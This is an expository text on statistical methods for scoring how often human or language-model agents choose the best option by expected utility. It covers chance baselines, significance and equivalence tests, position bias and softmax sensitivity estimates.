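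A wider tolerance changes what the rate measures, because near-best choices also count as hits. In problem 9, the four options have expected utilities of 33, 28, 25 and 24.5. If any option within 5 dollars of the best counts as a hit, two options qualify, and the chance baseline for that menu doubles from 1/4 to 1/2. The analyst has to apply the tolerance to both the baseline and the rate. Otherwise, the agent gets credit for hits that the looser rule made easier.

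When a menu lists the same option twice, the chance baseline depends on whether the duplicates count separately. Suppose a menu offers a certain 40 dollars, a 50 per cent chance of 100 dollars, and 100 dollars if a fair coin lands heads. The last two are the same gamble. Someone who picks a line at random scores a hit two times out of three, but someone who notices the duplicate and picks at random between the two distinct prospects does so half the time. If the menu repeated the 40 dollars instead, the figures would be one third and one half. Counting every line separately fits the definition of the uniform random chooser, but removing duplicates before the experiment is simpler.

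### Refusals and unreadable answers

Suppose two of the invented agent's four misses were unreadable replies to four-option problems. There are at least three ways to score them, and each needs a matching baseline.

| Treatment of the two replies | Rate | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 8/10 = 0.80 | 0.383 |
| Count them as misses | 8/12 = 0.67 | 0.361 |
| Credit each with its chance of a hit, 1/4 | 8.5/12 = 0.71 | 0.361 |

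Leaving out the menus with missing replies changes the baseline because the ten remaining menus are smaller on average. Leaving them out is reasonable if replies go missing for reasons unrelated to the decision, such as a length limit that cuts them off. Helzner did this, but it can have had little effect on his results because very few replies were missing in any of his 20 experimental conditions.

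Excluding refusals inflates the score of an agent that refuses when the choice is hard. Counting them as misses removes the incentive to refuse, and *AusClinBench* does this when it compares pairs of models on the same questions. But an agent that refuses every problem then scores below one that guesses every time, although neither has shown any ability to find the best option.

Giving chance credit avoids that result. The idea is close to an old scoring rule for multiple-choice exams, which *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) put to language models in a prompt: one point for a right answer, a loss of $1/(N-1)$ points for a wrong one and nothing for abstaining. A blind guess has an expected score of

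$$\frac{1}{N}\times 1 - \frac{N-1}{N}\times\frac{1}{N-1} = 0,$$

exactly the same as an abstention. A chooser who knows the rule gains by answering whenever its chance of being right is above $1/N$. If the agent didn't know that it could abstain without penalty, chance credit is only a convention for filling gaps, so it makes sense to report the number of gaps next to the rate.

### An option to defer

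Some menus let the chooser defer the decision. How to treat deferral depends on whether the analyst can value it. Gerasimou (2026), in *Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option*, distinguishes deferral from keeping the status quo. A tenant looking at new flats can compare them with the current one on rent, size and location, so the current flat is an ordinary option with its own expected utility and adds one to $N$. Deferral has no such attributes and the analyst can't observe its value, so no one can say whether it was the best option on the menu.

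In the second case the maximising rate should cover only the problems in which the agent made an active choice. Suppose a random chooser treats deferral as one more line on the menu. It picks each of the $N+1$ lines with probability $1/(N+1)$ and makes an active choice with probability $N/(N+1)$, so the share of its active choices that are hits is

$$\frac{1/(N+1)}{N/(N+1)} = \frac{1}{N}.$$

The usual rule therefore still works for any one menu size, but the average over the whole data set can change because an agent may defer more often at some sizes than at others.

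Gerasimou's paper has a model in which this happens. In its simplest version, the chooser behaves as if drawing an option from the menu twice, and takes an option only if it comes up both times. If the draws are uniformly random, the chooser acts on half of the two-option menus, a third of the three-option menus and a quarter of the four-option menus. In the invented data set, small menus would then be over-represented among the active choices, and the chance baseline for those choices would average 0.391 instead of 0.361.

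In the same model, deferral can also raise the rate of an agent that isn't random. Suppose each draw from a menu of two gives the better option 80 per cent of the time. If the agent must choose after one draw, its rate is 0.80. If it can defer unless two draws match, it takes the better option with probability 0.64, takes the worse one with probability 0.04, and otherwise defers. Its rate on active choices is then 0.64/0.68, or 0.94, although each draw is as unreliable as before.

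People seem to defer selectively. Gerasimou cites a study in which doctors were willing to prescribe a drug when it was the only one available for a condition, but some prescribed nothing when there were two to choose between. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues ran two experiments with real goods in which some subjects had to choose and others could defer at a small cost. When those who could defer did choose, their choices were generally more consistent. Consistent choices don't necessarily maximise a known utility, but the result is a good reason not to compare a rate from forced choices with one from optional choices. A rate of 0.94 also means something different when the agent has skipped a third of the problems, so a report of the rate should include the share of deferrals.

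### Choosing several options at once

A person who likes two options equally may want to choose both. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, allowed this in an experiment with six pairs of gift cards. Subjects saw all 50 possible menus of two, three or four pairs and could select as many pairs as they liked from each. The experimenter then drew one menu at random for payment. Subjects who had selected some but not all of its pairs could take one of those and keep 2.40 pounds, or switch to a pair they had left out and keep only 1.20. Subjects who had selected the whole menu got a random pair from it, so selecting everything was risky for anyone who wasn't indifferent.

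The experiment had no outside reference utility and hence no maximising rate, but it used a random chooser that fits this kind of design. A menu of $N$ options has $2^N - 1$ possible selections, leaving out the empty one, and the simulated chooser makes each with equal probability. Any particular option appears in $2^{N-1}$ of them. With one best option, the baseline then depends on what the analyst counts as a hit:

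| Menu size | The selection includes the best option | The selection is the best option alone | A random pick from the selection is the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 = 0.667 | 1/3 = 0.333 | 1/2 = 0.500 |
| 3 | 4/7 = 0.571 | 1/7 = 0.143 | 1/3 = 0.333 |
| 4 | 8/15 = 0.533 | 1/15 = 0.067 | 1/4 = 0.250 |
| All 50 menus | 0.589 | 0.177 | 0.358 |

The random-pick rule again gives a baseline of $1/N$, because the simulated chooser treats all the options alike. If $k$ options tie for best, the strict rule should require the selection to be exactly those options, and its baseline is still $1/(2^N-1)$.

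The most generous rule counts any selection that includes the best option as correct, so an agent can get a perfect score by always selecting everything. Three of the 141 participants did this on every menu, and Gerasimou excluded them because their choices carried no information. A baseline computed from the agent's own selection sizes accounts for such participants without excluding them. If the agent selects $s$ of $N$ options, a random selection of the same size includes the best one with probability $s/N$, which is 1 when the agent selects everything.

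That version may be fairer to ordinary subjects too. The simulated chooser selects a single option on 67 per cent of two-option menus, 43 per cent of three-option menus and 27 per cent of four-option menus. For the remaining 138 people, the figures were 84, 46 and 29 per cent. The simulation is close to their behaviour on the larger menus, but on two-option menus it selects both options about twice as often as they did. If the chance rate for two-option menus is calculated from these people's own selection sizes, it is 0.58 instead of 0.67.

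An analyst can also score each option separately, by whether the agent was right to include it or leave it out. *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests models' understanding of industrial machines, does this for questions with several correct answers. A random guess on each option is right half the time, so the baseline is 1/2.

*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2026) reports the later version of the experiment, which adds a treatment where subjects can also avoid or delay choosing at a small expected cost. If deferring counts as selecting nothing, a random chooser has $2^N$ equally likely responses. It includes the best option half the time and selects it alone with probability $1/2^N$. Utility maximisation best explained 33 per cent of the subjects, and models of incomplete preferences best explained another 22 per cent. An analyst who counts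 a deferral as a miss would be judging people in the latter group by a complete ranking they don't have.

### The chance-corrected rate

The chance-corrected rate puts rates with different baselines on one scale, where chance is 0 and perfect maximising is 1:

$$C = \frac{R-b}{1-b}$$

For the invented agent it is (0.667 − 0.361)/(1 − 0.361), or 0.48. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses the same rescaling to compare tests of language models in which chance agreement ranges from 1/5 to 1/2. A negative value means the agent did worse than chance, as it would if it sought out bad options.

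One way to interpret 0.48 is that the agent identifies the best option in 48 per cent of problems and guesses uniformly in the rest, which would make it right in 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.361 = 0.67 of all problems. But any agent with this success rate would get the same 0.48, even if it never guessed, so the figure is not evidence that the agent behaves this way.

Some benchmarks correct each question's score for chance before averaging. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how models understand audiovisual art, does this because its questions have different numbers of options, and *AusClinBench* uses the same method. On a question with $N$ options, a hit scores 1 and a miss scores $-1/(N-1)$, as in the exam rule. A miss therefore loses a full point when there are two options and a third of a point when there are four.

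The two methods can disagree when menu sizes vary. Suppose the invented agent has three hits on the menus of two, three on the menus of three and two on the menus of four. Correcting each problem first gives 0.49, while correcting the overall rate gives 0.48. If all four misses had been on menus of two, the first method would give 0.33, and if they had all been on menus of four, it would give 0.56. The second method would still give 0.48 in both cases. Both methods give a uniform random chooser an average of 0 and a perfect maximiser 1, so neither is wrong, but a published figure is hard to use unless the paper states which method was used.

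### Agents that faced different menus

Pooling all the menus into one rate can reverse a comparison between agents. Agents P and Q each face 100 problems, but most of P's menus have two options and most of Q's have four.

| Agent | Menus of two | Menus of four | Pooled rate | Baseline | Chance-corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 56 of 80 (0.70) | 8 of 20 (0.40) | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
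| Q | 16 of 20 (0.80) | 40 of 80 (0.50) | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

Q does 10 percentage points better on each menu size, but its pooled rate is 8 points lower because it had more of the difficult menus. After correcting for chance, Q is slightly ahead.

The correction won't always give a fair comparison, because it allows for how often a guess succeeds but not for how much harder it is to find the best of four options than the better of two. If Q had the same rates as P on each menu size, 0.70 and 0.40, its pooled rate would be 0.46 and its corrected rate 0.23, compared with P's corrected rate of 0.35. The two agents would appear to differ even though they were equally good on menus of the same size.

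Reporting the rate for each menu size avoids the problem. If readers want a single number, the analyst can weight those rates by the same mix of menu sizes for P and Q. With equal weight on the two sizes, P scores 0.55 and Q scores 0.65, and the 10-point difference is visible again.

Splitting the data makes each figure less certain. The invented agent's rates by size are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.50, but each comes from four problems, so one different choice would change it by 25 percentage points.

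## Testing a rate against chance and against simple rules

The invented agent took the best option in 8 of its 12 problems, while a uniform random chooser would average 4.33. A random chooser could also get 8 by luck, so the next step is to calculate how often that would happen.

### The exact test

On these menus, a uniform random chooser is like someone tossing twelve unequal coins. Four of them land heads half the time, four a third of the time and four a quarter of the time. The number of heads follows a Poisson binomial distribution. If the tosses are independent, its variance is the sum of the separate variances:

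$$\sigma^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{N_i}\left(1-\frac{1}{N_i}\right)$$

The variance for the data set is 4 × 1/4 + 4 × 2/9 + 4 × 3/16 = 2.64, so the standard deviation is 1.62 hits. The agent's 8 hits are 2.26 standard deviations above the number expected by chance.

With so few problems it is easy to find the exact probability by counting. There are $2^4 \times 3^4 \times 4^4 = 331{,}776$ ways to answer the twelve problems, and a uniform random chooser is equally likely to produce any of them. A menu of $N$ options has one way to hit and $N-1$ ways to miss, so the number of ways to get exactly $k$ hits is the coefficient of $x^k$ in

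$$(1+x)^4(2+x)^4(3+x)^4.$$

The coefficients from $x^8$ to $x^{12}$ add up to 9,171. A uniform random chooser therefore gets 8 or more hits with probability 9,171/331,776, or 0.028.

| Hits out of 12 | Probability of at least this many by chance |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.232 |
| 7 | 0.093 |
| 8 | 0.028 |
| 9 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.001 |

This result is suggestive but fragile, since one fewer hit would have raised the probability to 0.093. An analyst who would have been equally interested in a surprisingly low score should double the 0.028 to 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The probability also depends on the reference utility. With square-root utility, the agent had 9 hits and the probability falls to 0.006. An analyst who tries both utilities and reports the smaller probability is more likely to get a low value by chance.

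For larger data sets a computer can do the sum in stages. *Approximating the Sum of Independent Non-Identical Binomial Random Variables* (2017) describes the procedure: find the distribution of hits for each menu size, combine the first two with

$$P(S=s)=\sum_{i=0}^{s}P(X_1=i)\,P(X_2=s-i),$$

and then add the remaining sizes one at a time. Rounding errors can build up when there are many groups, but three or four menu sizes cause no trouble.

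Approximations are less reliable in small samples. A normal curve gives a probability of 0.012 at 2.26 standard deviations, less than half the true value. *Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated Data* (2013), which uses the same distribution to look for invented laboratory counts, warns that the normal curve generally understates the upper tail. Starting the tail at 7.5 instead of 8 raises the figure to 0.026. Treating all twelve coins as having the average probability of 0.361 gives 0.031. This estimate is cautious here because equal coins have a slightly larger variance than unequal ones with the same average.

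### How many choices a test needs

With 300 choices and the same mix of menu sizes, the rate from choosing at random has a standard deviation of 0.027, so about 95 per cent of random rates fall between 0.31 and 0.41. An agent that kept up a rate of 0.67 would be eleven standard deviations above chance.

Smaller advantages need much more data. Let $\sigma_0$ be the standard deviation of a single random choice, which is 0.469 for this mix, and let $\sigma_1=\sqrt{R(1-R)}$ for an agent whose true rate is $R$. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that agent with a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the analyst needs roughly

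$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\,\sigma_0+0.842\,\sigma_1}{R-b}\right)^2.$$

| True rate | Lead over the 0.361 baseline | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 20 points | 35 |
| 0.46 | 10 points | 140 |
| 0.41 | 5 points | 560 |

Halving the lead quadruples the number of choices.

### When a rate does not beat chance

Suppose an agent knows the best option in 30 per cent of problems and guesses in the rest. Its true rate on the twelve menus is 0.55, well above chance, but it will get the 8 hits needed for a probability below 0.05 only 31 per cent of the time. Getting fewer than 8 hits therefore doesn't show that an agent chooses at random.

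Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, point out that a result may be non-significant because there is no meaningful difference or because the data are too few or too noisy to reveal one. An equivalence test helps to distinguish these cases. The analyst first decides how far from chance a rate would have to be to matter, then tests whether the data can rule out a difference that large in either direction. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends fixing those bounds in advance. The choice of bounds has to rest on knowledge of the subject rather than on statistics. In research on back pain, for example, *Making 'null effects' informative* cites a bound of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, because patients begin to feel slightly better at that point.

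Suppose that a difference of up to 5 percentage points between a maximising rate and chance is too small to matter. On the standard mix of menus, chance is 0.361, so the bounds are 0.311 and 0.411. An agent with 108 hits in 300 has a rate of 0.360 and a 90 per cent confidence interval of about 0.315 to 0.405. Because the interval lies inside the bounds, the analyst can call the rate practically equal to chance. This is equivalent to passing a one-sided 5 per cent test against each bound. An agent with 4 hits in 12 has an interval of roughly 0.11 to 0.56, which is too wide to show whether the rate is close to chance.

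Equivalence tests also need a lot of data. With 300 choices, someone choosing uniformly at random would pass this test only 16 per cent of the time, because their rate would have to fall within about half a percentage point of the baseline. They would need around 750 choices to have an 80 per cent chance of passing.

A rate close to 1/N doesn't show that an agent chooses at random. An agent that always takes the first of N options will also score close to 1/N if the best option is equally likely to be in any position.

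### Repeated answers to the same problem

Counting a language model's repeated answers to the same question as separate choices can overstate the evidence. Suppose a model faces the twelve problems 20 times each and always repeats its first answer. It now has 160 hits out of 240 instead of 8 out of 12. If the 240 answers were independent, this would be ten standard deviations above chance. But the evidence is no stronger than before, because the other 228 answers only repeat the first twelve.

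Most models fall between perfect repetition and complete independence. If a model answers each of $n$ problems $m$ times, and $\rho$ is the correlation between hits on the same problem, the answers are worth about

$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 240 answers are worth 23.

Repeated answers show how a model's choices on one menu are distributed. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation. For the seven models with public weights, they could read the exact probability of each answer from a single pass through the network. For most of the commercial models, they estimated it from 20 or more queries per menu. Once the exact probability is known, further samples add no information about that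 menu, and repeated sampling of one menu is not a substitute for testing others.

An analyst with repeated answers can average them within each problem and treat each problem as one observation. The analyst can then test the result by keeping the answers fixed and randomly reassigning, many times, which option on each menu counts as best. The p-value is the share of reassignments in which the agent does at least as well as it did with the true labels. For the model that always gives the same answer to a repeated problem, this gives 0.028, which is the correct value.

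Samples taken in one session can also share a quirk that disappears in the next. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines experiments in which language models chose between two descriptions of a product or film, one of them written by a language model. GPT-3.5 did the same film comparison in two runs on the same day, and picked the first description 11 per cent of the time in one run and 49 per cent in the other. Taking more samples within either run alone would not have revealed this difference.

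### The best of many attempts

Researchers often try several prompts or models and report the highest score. If a random chooser gets at least $k$ hits with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $t$ independent random choosers reaches $k$ is $1-(1-p)^t$. For at least 8 hits on the twelve menus, $p$ is 0.028. With 20 random choosers, the chance that at least one gets 8 or more is 43 per cent, and the best of the 20 scores 7.4 hits on average, a rate of 0.62. The invented agent's rate of 0.67 would therefore be unremarkable if it were the best of 20 prompts.

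More choices per attempt reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. On 300 choices with the same mix, the highest rate among 20 random choosers is expected to be about 0.41, at the upper edge of the range that contains 95 per cent of the rates of single random choosers. The highest rate will be above that range about 40 per cent of the time.

Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose using this expected maximum as the baseline whenever a paper reports the best of several prompts. If $F(k)$ is the probability that one random chooser gets $k$ hits or fewer, the expected best rate of $t$ choosers is

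$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n}k\left[F(k)^t-F(k-1)^t\right].$$

Their derivation assumes that every question has the same number of options, but their code also handles questions with different numbers of options by replacing $F$ with the Poisson binomial version. On 100 two-option questions, the best of 10 random choosers is expected to score 0.575. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 random choosers for the expected best score to reach 0.575.

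Yauney and Mimno applied the baseline to six small language models on 16 tasks, choosing the best of up to 200 sets of worked examples for the prompt. Of the 288 best scores, 255 beat ordinary chance, but only 199 beat the best score expected from the random choosers, so the stricter baseline ruled out 22 per cent of the apparent successes. The models were deliberately weak and the tasks hard. When Yauney and Mimno reanalysed published results from stronger models, the stricter baseline ruled out between 3 and 10 per cent.

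The formula treats the attempts as independent, but prompts for one model rarely are. If 20 prompts produce nearly identical answers, they give little more than one chance of a lucky result, so a baseline for 20 attempts is too strict. A cleaner solution is to choose the prompt on one set of problems and report its rate on another, where ordinary chance is again the right comparison. Either way, readers need to know how many attempts were made. In a sample of 20 papers from a 2023 conference, Yauney and Mimno found three that reported the best of several prompts, and only one of those gave the number of times it had used the data.

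### Rules that ignore expected utility

Beating a uniform random chooser doesn't show that an agent weighs utilities and probabilities. Suppose a test has 100 problems, each offering a choice between a sure amount of money and a gamble, and the gamble has the higher expected utility in 70 of them. An agent that always gambles scores 0.70. A coin flipper would score 0.70 or higher only about once in 25,000 attempts, so the agent easily beats chance without considering the probabilities.

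The analyst should also check the rules of always choosing the safest option, the first one listed, or the one with the largest prize. When a menu offers one certain amount and one gamble, the gamble normally has the largest prize, so the largest-prize rule is the same as always gambling. On longer menus the rules can differ. Someone following the largest-prize rule would choose the 100-dollar gamble in problem 1, which is right, and the 10 per cent chance of 200 dollars in problem 9, which is wrong. To find a rule's score, the analyst applies it to every menu and counts the hits. This requires no sampling, so it can be done before the experiment.

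A comparison between an agent and a rule depends on the problems where they choose differently. Suppose the agent scores 78 on the 100 problems and the always-gamble rule scores 70. If they choose differently on 20 problems, the agent must be right on 14 of those and the rule on 6. If each were equally likely to be right when they disagree, the agent would be right on 14 or more of the 20 with probability 0.058. In this example, a rate of 0.78 is overwhelming evidence that the agent does better than a coin flip, but only weak evidence that it does better than a rule that ignores the odds.

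It is better to design the test so that always gambling does not earn a high score. If the gamble is best in exactly 50 of the 100 problems, this rule scores 0.50. If the data have already been collected, the analyst can get the same protection by calculating the rate separately for problems in which the gamble is best and for the rest, then averaging the two rates. The always-gamble rule scores 1 and 0, which average 0.50, while an agent that finds the best option 70 per cent of the time in both kinds of problem still scores 0.70.

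A design that is balanced for one reference utility may be unbalanced for another. For example, ten problems might each offer a choice between a 50 per cent chance of 100 dollars and a certain amount, with the certain amounts running from 2 to 92 dollars in steps of 10. By expected value, the certain amount is best in five problems, so always choosing it scores 0.50. With square-root utility, the certain amount is best in the seven problems where it exceeds 25 dollars, so the same rule scores 0.70.

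### Probability matching

Someone who bets repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time should always bet on heads, because that choice has the higher expected utility. Many people instead bet on heads about 70 per cent of the time, which psychologists call probability matching. A matcher therefore has a maximising rate of 0.70, but wins only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of bets, whereas always betting on heads wins 70 per cent.

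In *To maximize or randomize?* (Lo, Marlowe and Zhang, 2021), 82 volunteers each guessed 200 times which of two film stars a computer would show next. One star appeared 70 per cent of the time, which the volunteers had to learn as they went along. A right guess earned two virtual dollars, and a wrong one earned nothing for some volunteers and one dollar for others. Under both payments, always guessing the more frequent star earns the most on average. There was strong evidence of matching, which means guessing each star about as often as it appears. Volunteers who had taken classes in probability or statistics randomised more than others, as did those who wrongly believed they had found a pattern.

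A rate of 0.70 over 200 guesses is more than five standard deviations above the baseline of 0.5. A test against chance would show that the matcher has learned which star is more common, but not whether they maximise. Changing the odds is more informative. A matcher's rate would rise to 0.90 with a 90–10 split and fall to 0.60 with a 60–40 split, whereas a maximiser who knows the odds would stay at 1.

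The 0.70 also depends on how the analyst scores the game. Scoring against the true probabilities counts a guess of the rarer star as a miss, even in the early rounds, when the volunteer may still be learning the odds. *Lo and colleagues* show one participant who guessed the rarer star only in the first few rounds.

### Position and label bias

Language models often favour an option because of where it appears. In 27 runs described in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, the share of choices that went to the first description ranged from 11 to 92 per cent, and position decided the answer on a median of 40 per cent of items. This bias was weaker for most models in *PerSo* (2026), a test of how well models understand persuasion. There, 12 of 15 models chose the first of two randomly ordered options between 45 and 58 per cent of the time, and the other three leaned towards the second. *LLM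 Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports a stronger position bias in people than in language models when both chose from randomly ordered lists of 48 songs without seeing what others had picked.

A random chooser with such a habit needs its own baseline. For menus of one size, let $q_j$ be the share of its choices that go to position $j$, and let $f_j$ be the share of menus with the best option in that position. Its expected rate is

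$$b=\sum_{j=1}^{N} q_j f_j.$$

Suppose there are two options and the best one comes first in 70 per cent of the menus. A chooser that takes the first option 92 per cent of the time, without reading either, scores 0.92 × 0.7 + 0.08 × 0.3 = 0.67. If the best option appears equally often in each of the $N$ positions, each $f_j$ is $1/N$ and the sum is $1/N$, the ordinary chance baseline, whatever position the chooser favours.

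The analyst shouldn't estimate $q_j$ from unbalanced menus. The first option is best on 70 per cent of them, so a perfect maximiser would also choose it 70 per cent of the time, and the formula would count part of its skill as habit. Menus whose options differ only in position give a cleaner estimate.

Buchanan and Foster made such menus by offering the same portfolio twice, once as option A and once as option B. An unbiased chooser should split its answers evenly. Their index is

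$$1-\frac{|P(A)-P(B)|}{P(A)+P(B)},$$

which is 1 for an even split and 0 when every answer goes to one label. Nine of the twelve models averaged below 0.1, which corresponds to one label getting more than 95 per cent of the answers. The most even-handed, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 0.84, or about 58 to 42. Option A always came first, so the test can't separate a liking for the letter from a liking for the position, although Buchanan and Foster report that randomly chosen labels made no meaningful difference.

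The wording of the question can change the bias. When Buchanan and Foster put the two portfolios in a compact table, the index for Ministral 3 8B rose from 0.09 to 0.72, while the index for Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.80 to 0.49. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) suggests that asking which item a model would "select first", instead of which it prefers, may favour items earlier in the alphabet. A bias measured with one prompt is therefore a poor basis for correcting the rate measured with another.

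A strong position bias between identical options does no harm in itself, since either answer yields the same portfolio. Buchanan and Foster write in their main text that models show the bias only in that case, but an appendix to their paper shows it in other cases too. They gave seven models pairs of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14 per cent of pairs when a higher return came with more risk, and in 42 per cent when the two portfolios had equal utility by the model's own estimated preferences.

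In the 14 per cent of pairs where an agent picks the same position in both orders, it scores exactly one hit out of two. If it finds the best option in the other 86 per cent, its maximising rate is 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.93. Showing both orders keeps the bias from raising the score but doesn't recover the choices that position decided.

Randomly shuffling each menu balances the positions only on average. With 100 two-option problems, the best option will often come first in 45 or 55 of them, so always choosing the first option will score 0.45 or 0.55. Showing every menu in both orders makes that rule's score exactly 0.50. Longer menus can be balanced by rotating the options so that each appears equally often in every position. *CCD-Bench* (2025) did almost exactly this with 2,182 dilemmas that had ten answers each, and found negligible position effects in the combined choices of 17 models.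 Pooling may hide some of the bias, because a model that favours early answers can offset one that favours late answers.

In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave language models between 5 and 160 candidate answers, only one of which was correct. As the list grew, the models favoured early candidates more and had more trouble finding a correct answer placed late. Combining a model's answers over several shuffled orders raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points with 160 candidates. An analyst can use the same method for a maximising rate, but the resulting rate measures the model together with the shuffling procedure. The rate from single answers is more relevant to someone who will use the model with a single prompt.

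In tasks where the chooser learns from results, position can also affect what it learns. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) used a card game with four decks, some better than others. The model strongly tended to start with the deck in one position, so the arrangement largely determined whether it began with a good deck. The researchers shuffled the decks periodically during the game. The model still learned to favour a good deck, but the way the options appeared continued to influence its choices.

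## From the rate to an estimate of sensitivity

Choosing the best option 80 per cent of the time is more impressive when the options are nearly equal than when one is much better than the rest. The chance baseline doesn't reflect this difference. To separate an agent's ability from the difficulty of its menus, the analyst needs a model of how the error rate changes with the gap in expected utility between options. The most common model is the softmax rule, whose single parameter measures how closely choices follow expected utility.

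### The softmax rule

Under the softmax rule, the probability that an agent picks option $a$ from menu $M$ is

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\alpha\,EU(a)}}{\sum_{b\in M}e^{\alpha\,EU(b)}}$$

where the sensitivity $\alpha$ is zero or any positive number. When $\alpha$ is 0, every exponential equals 1 and the agent picks each of the $N$ options with probability $1/N$, like the uniform random chooser. As $\alpha$ grows towards infinity, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. If several options tie for best, they share that probability equally.

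The odds between any two options depend only on $\alpha$ and the utility gap between them:

$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}=e^{\alpha\,[EU(a)-EU(b)]}$$

If utilities run from 0 to 1 and $\alpha$ is 20, an agent is 7.4 times as likely to pick an option as one that is 0.1 worse, and 55 times as likely to pick it as one that is 0.2 worse.

Economists know the rule as the multinomial logit and often call $\alpha$ the precision, written $\lambda$. In physics, the same rule is the Boltzmann distribution, with $1/\alpha$ as the temperature. Language models also have a temperature setting, which controls how randomly they pick each word, but it is not the same quantity as $1/\alpha$.

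Helzner proves that the probability of choosing a best option always rises with $\alpha$ unless all the options are equal. The probability of choosing the second-best option can also rise before it falls, so choosing it more often doesn't necessarily indicate lower sensitivity. Suppose three options have expected utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0. A random chooser picks the second one 33 per cent of the time. An agent with an $\alpha$ of 2.2 picks it 42 per cent of the time, because it usually avoids the worst option but barely distinguishes between the other two. At an $\alpha$ of 20, the agent picks it only 12 per cent of the time.

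### How gaps and menu size set the rate

If every rival on a menu of $N$ options is worse than the best by the same gap $d$, the softmax rule gives a maximising rate of

$$\frac{1}{1+(N-1)\,e^{-\alpha d}}.$$

The table shows this rate for an $\alpha$ of 20.

| Gap between the best option and each rival | Two options | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
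| 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The same agent's rate can thus range from 0.33 to 0.98, depending on its menus. When $\alpha$ is low, the rate stays close to chance even if the gap is fairly large. With two options and a gap of 0.1, for example, an $\alpha$ of 1 gives a rate of 0.525, compared with 0.5 for random choice.

Correcting for chance doesn't remove the effect of menu size. With a gap of 0.1, the chance-corrected rates are 0.76 for two options, 0.68 for three and 0.61 for four. A constant $\alpha$ predicts this decline, so a falling rate on longer menus isn't evidence that long menus overload an agent. Helzner suggests testing for overload by letting $\alpha$ vary with menu size in the model, but this needs an experiment designed for the purpose.

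The correction can also overstate an agent's sensitivity. An agent choosing between two options whose expected utilities differ by 0.1 might pick the better one at a rate of 0.88. If the menu gains two more options, each 0.5 below the best, the agent almost never picks them, so its rate stays at 0.88. But the baseline drops from 0.50 to 0.25, which raises the chance-corrected rate from 0.76 to 0.84.

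The average gap isn't enough to predict the rate. If half the two-option menus have a gap of 0.02 and half have a gap of 0.18, the average is 0.1, but an $\alpha$ of 20 gives a rate of 0.79, compared with 0.88 if every menu had a gap of 0.1. The high rate on the very easy menus can't offset the low rate on the very hard ones, because no rate can go above 1. An analyst who wants to convert a published rate into an $\alpha$ therefore needs the gaps on all the menus.

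### Estimating α from choices

The usual method is to find the $\alpha$ that makes the observed choices most probable. To simplify the invented data set, suppose that every rival is 10 dollars worse than the best option, as in problem 1. The best-fitting $\alpha$ is then 0.133 per dollar, the value at which the expected number of hits equals the agent's 8. It implies hit rates of 0.79, 0.65 and 0.56 on menus of two, three and four options.

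However, twelve choices give only an imprecise estimate of $\alpha$, with an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.26. With a 10-dollar gap between two options, an agent with $\alpha = 0.01$ would choose correctly 52 per cent of the time, and an agent with $\alpha = 0.26$ would do so 93 per cent of the time.

When the gaps differ between menus, the estimate of $\alpha$ depends on the size of the gaps where the agent makes mistakes, which the maximising rate ignores. The best-fitting $\alpha$ is the value at which the model's predicted total expected utility equals the total expected utility of the options the agent chose. Mistakes on large gaps therefore lower the estimate more than mistakes on small ones. Suppose two agents each face 100 menus of two options, half with a gap of 0.02 and half with a gap of 0.2, and both choose the better option 80 times. If one agent makes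 all its mistakes on the small gaps, its estimated $\alpha$ is about 28. If the other makes ten mistakes on each kind of menu, its estimated $\alpha$ is about 8.

The analyst should also check the fit, as the second estimate shows. An $\alpha$ of 8 predicts a rate of 0.54 on the small gaps and 0.83 on the large ones, but that agent scored 0.80 on both. An agent that sometimes picked at random, regardless of the gap, would score equally on both, and the softmax rule describes such behaviour badly.

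An agent that picks the best option every time has no finite estimate of $\alpha$, because larger values always fit better. Suppose the invented agent had scored 12 out of 12, on menus where every rival was 0.1 below the best. The chance of that record would be 6 per cent if $\alpha$ were 20, 65 per cent if it were 40, and 94 per cent if it were 60. The data still support a lower bound, since any $\alpha$ below about 19 would produce the record less than 5 per cent of the time.

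A Bayesian analysis gives a finite estimate because it starts from a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each value of $\alpha$ is before any data arrive. But if the agent maximises expected utility in every choice, the upper end of the estimated range comes from the prior. An agent that seeks out bad options gets the same estimate as one that chooses by coin flip, because $\alpha$ can't go below 0.

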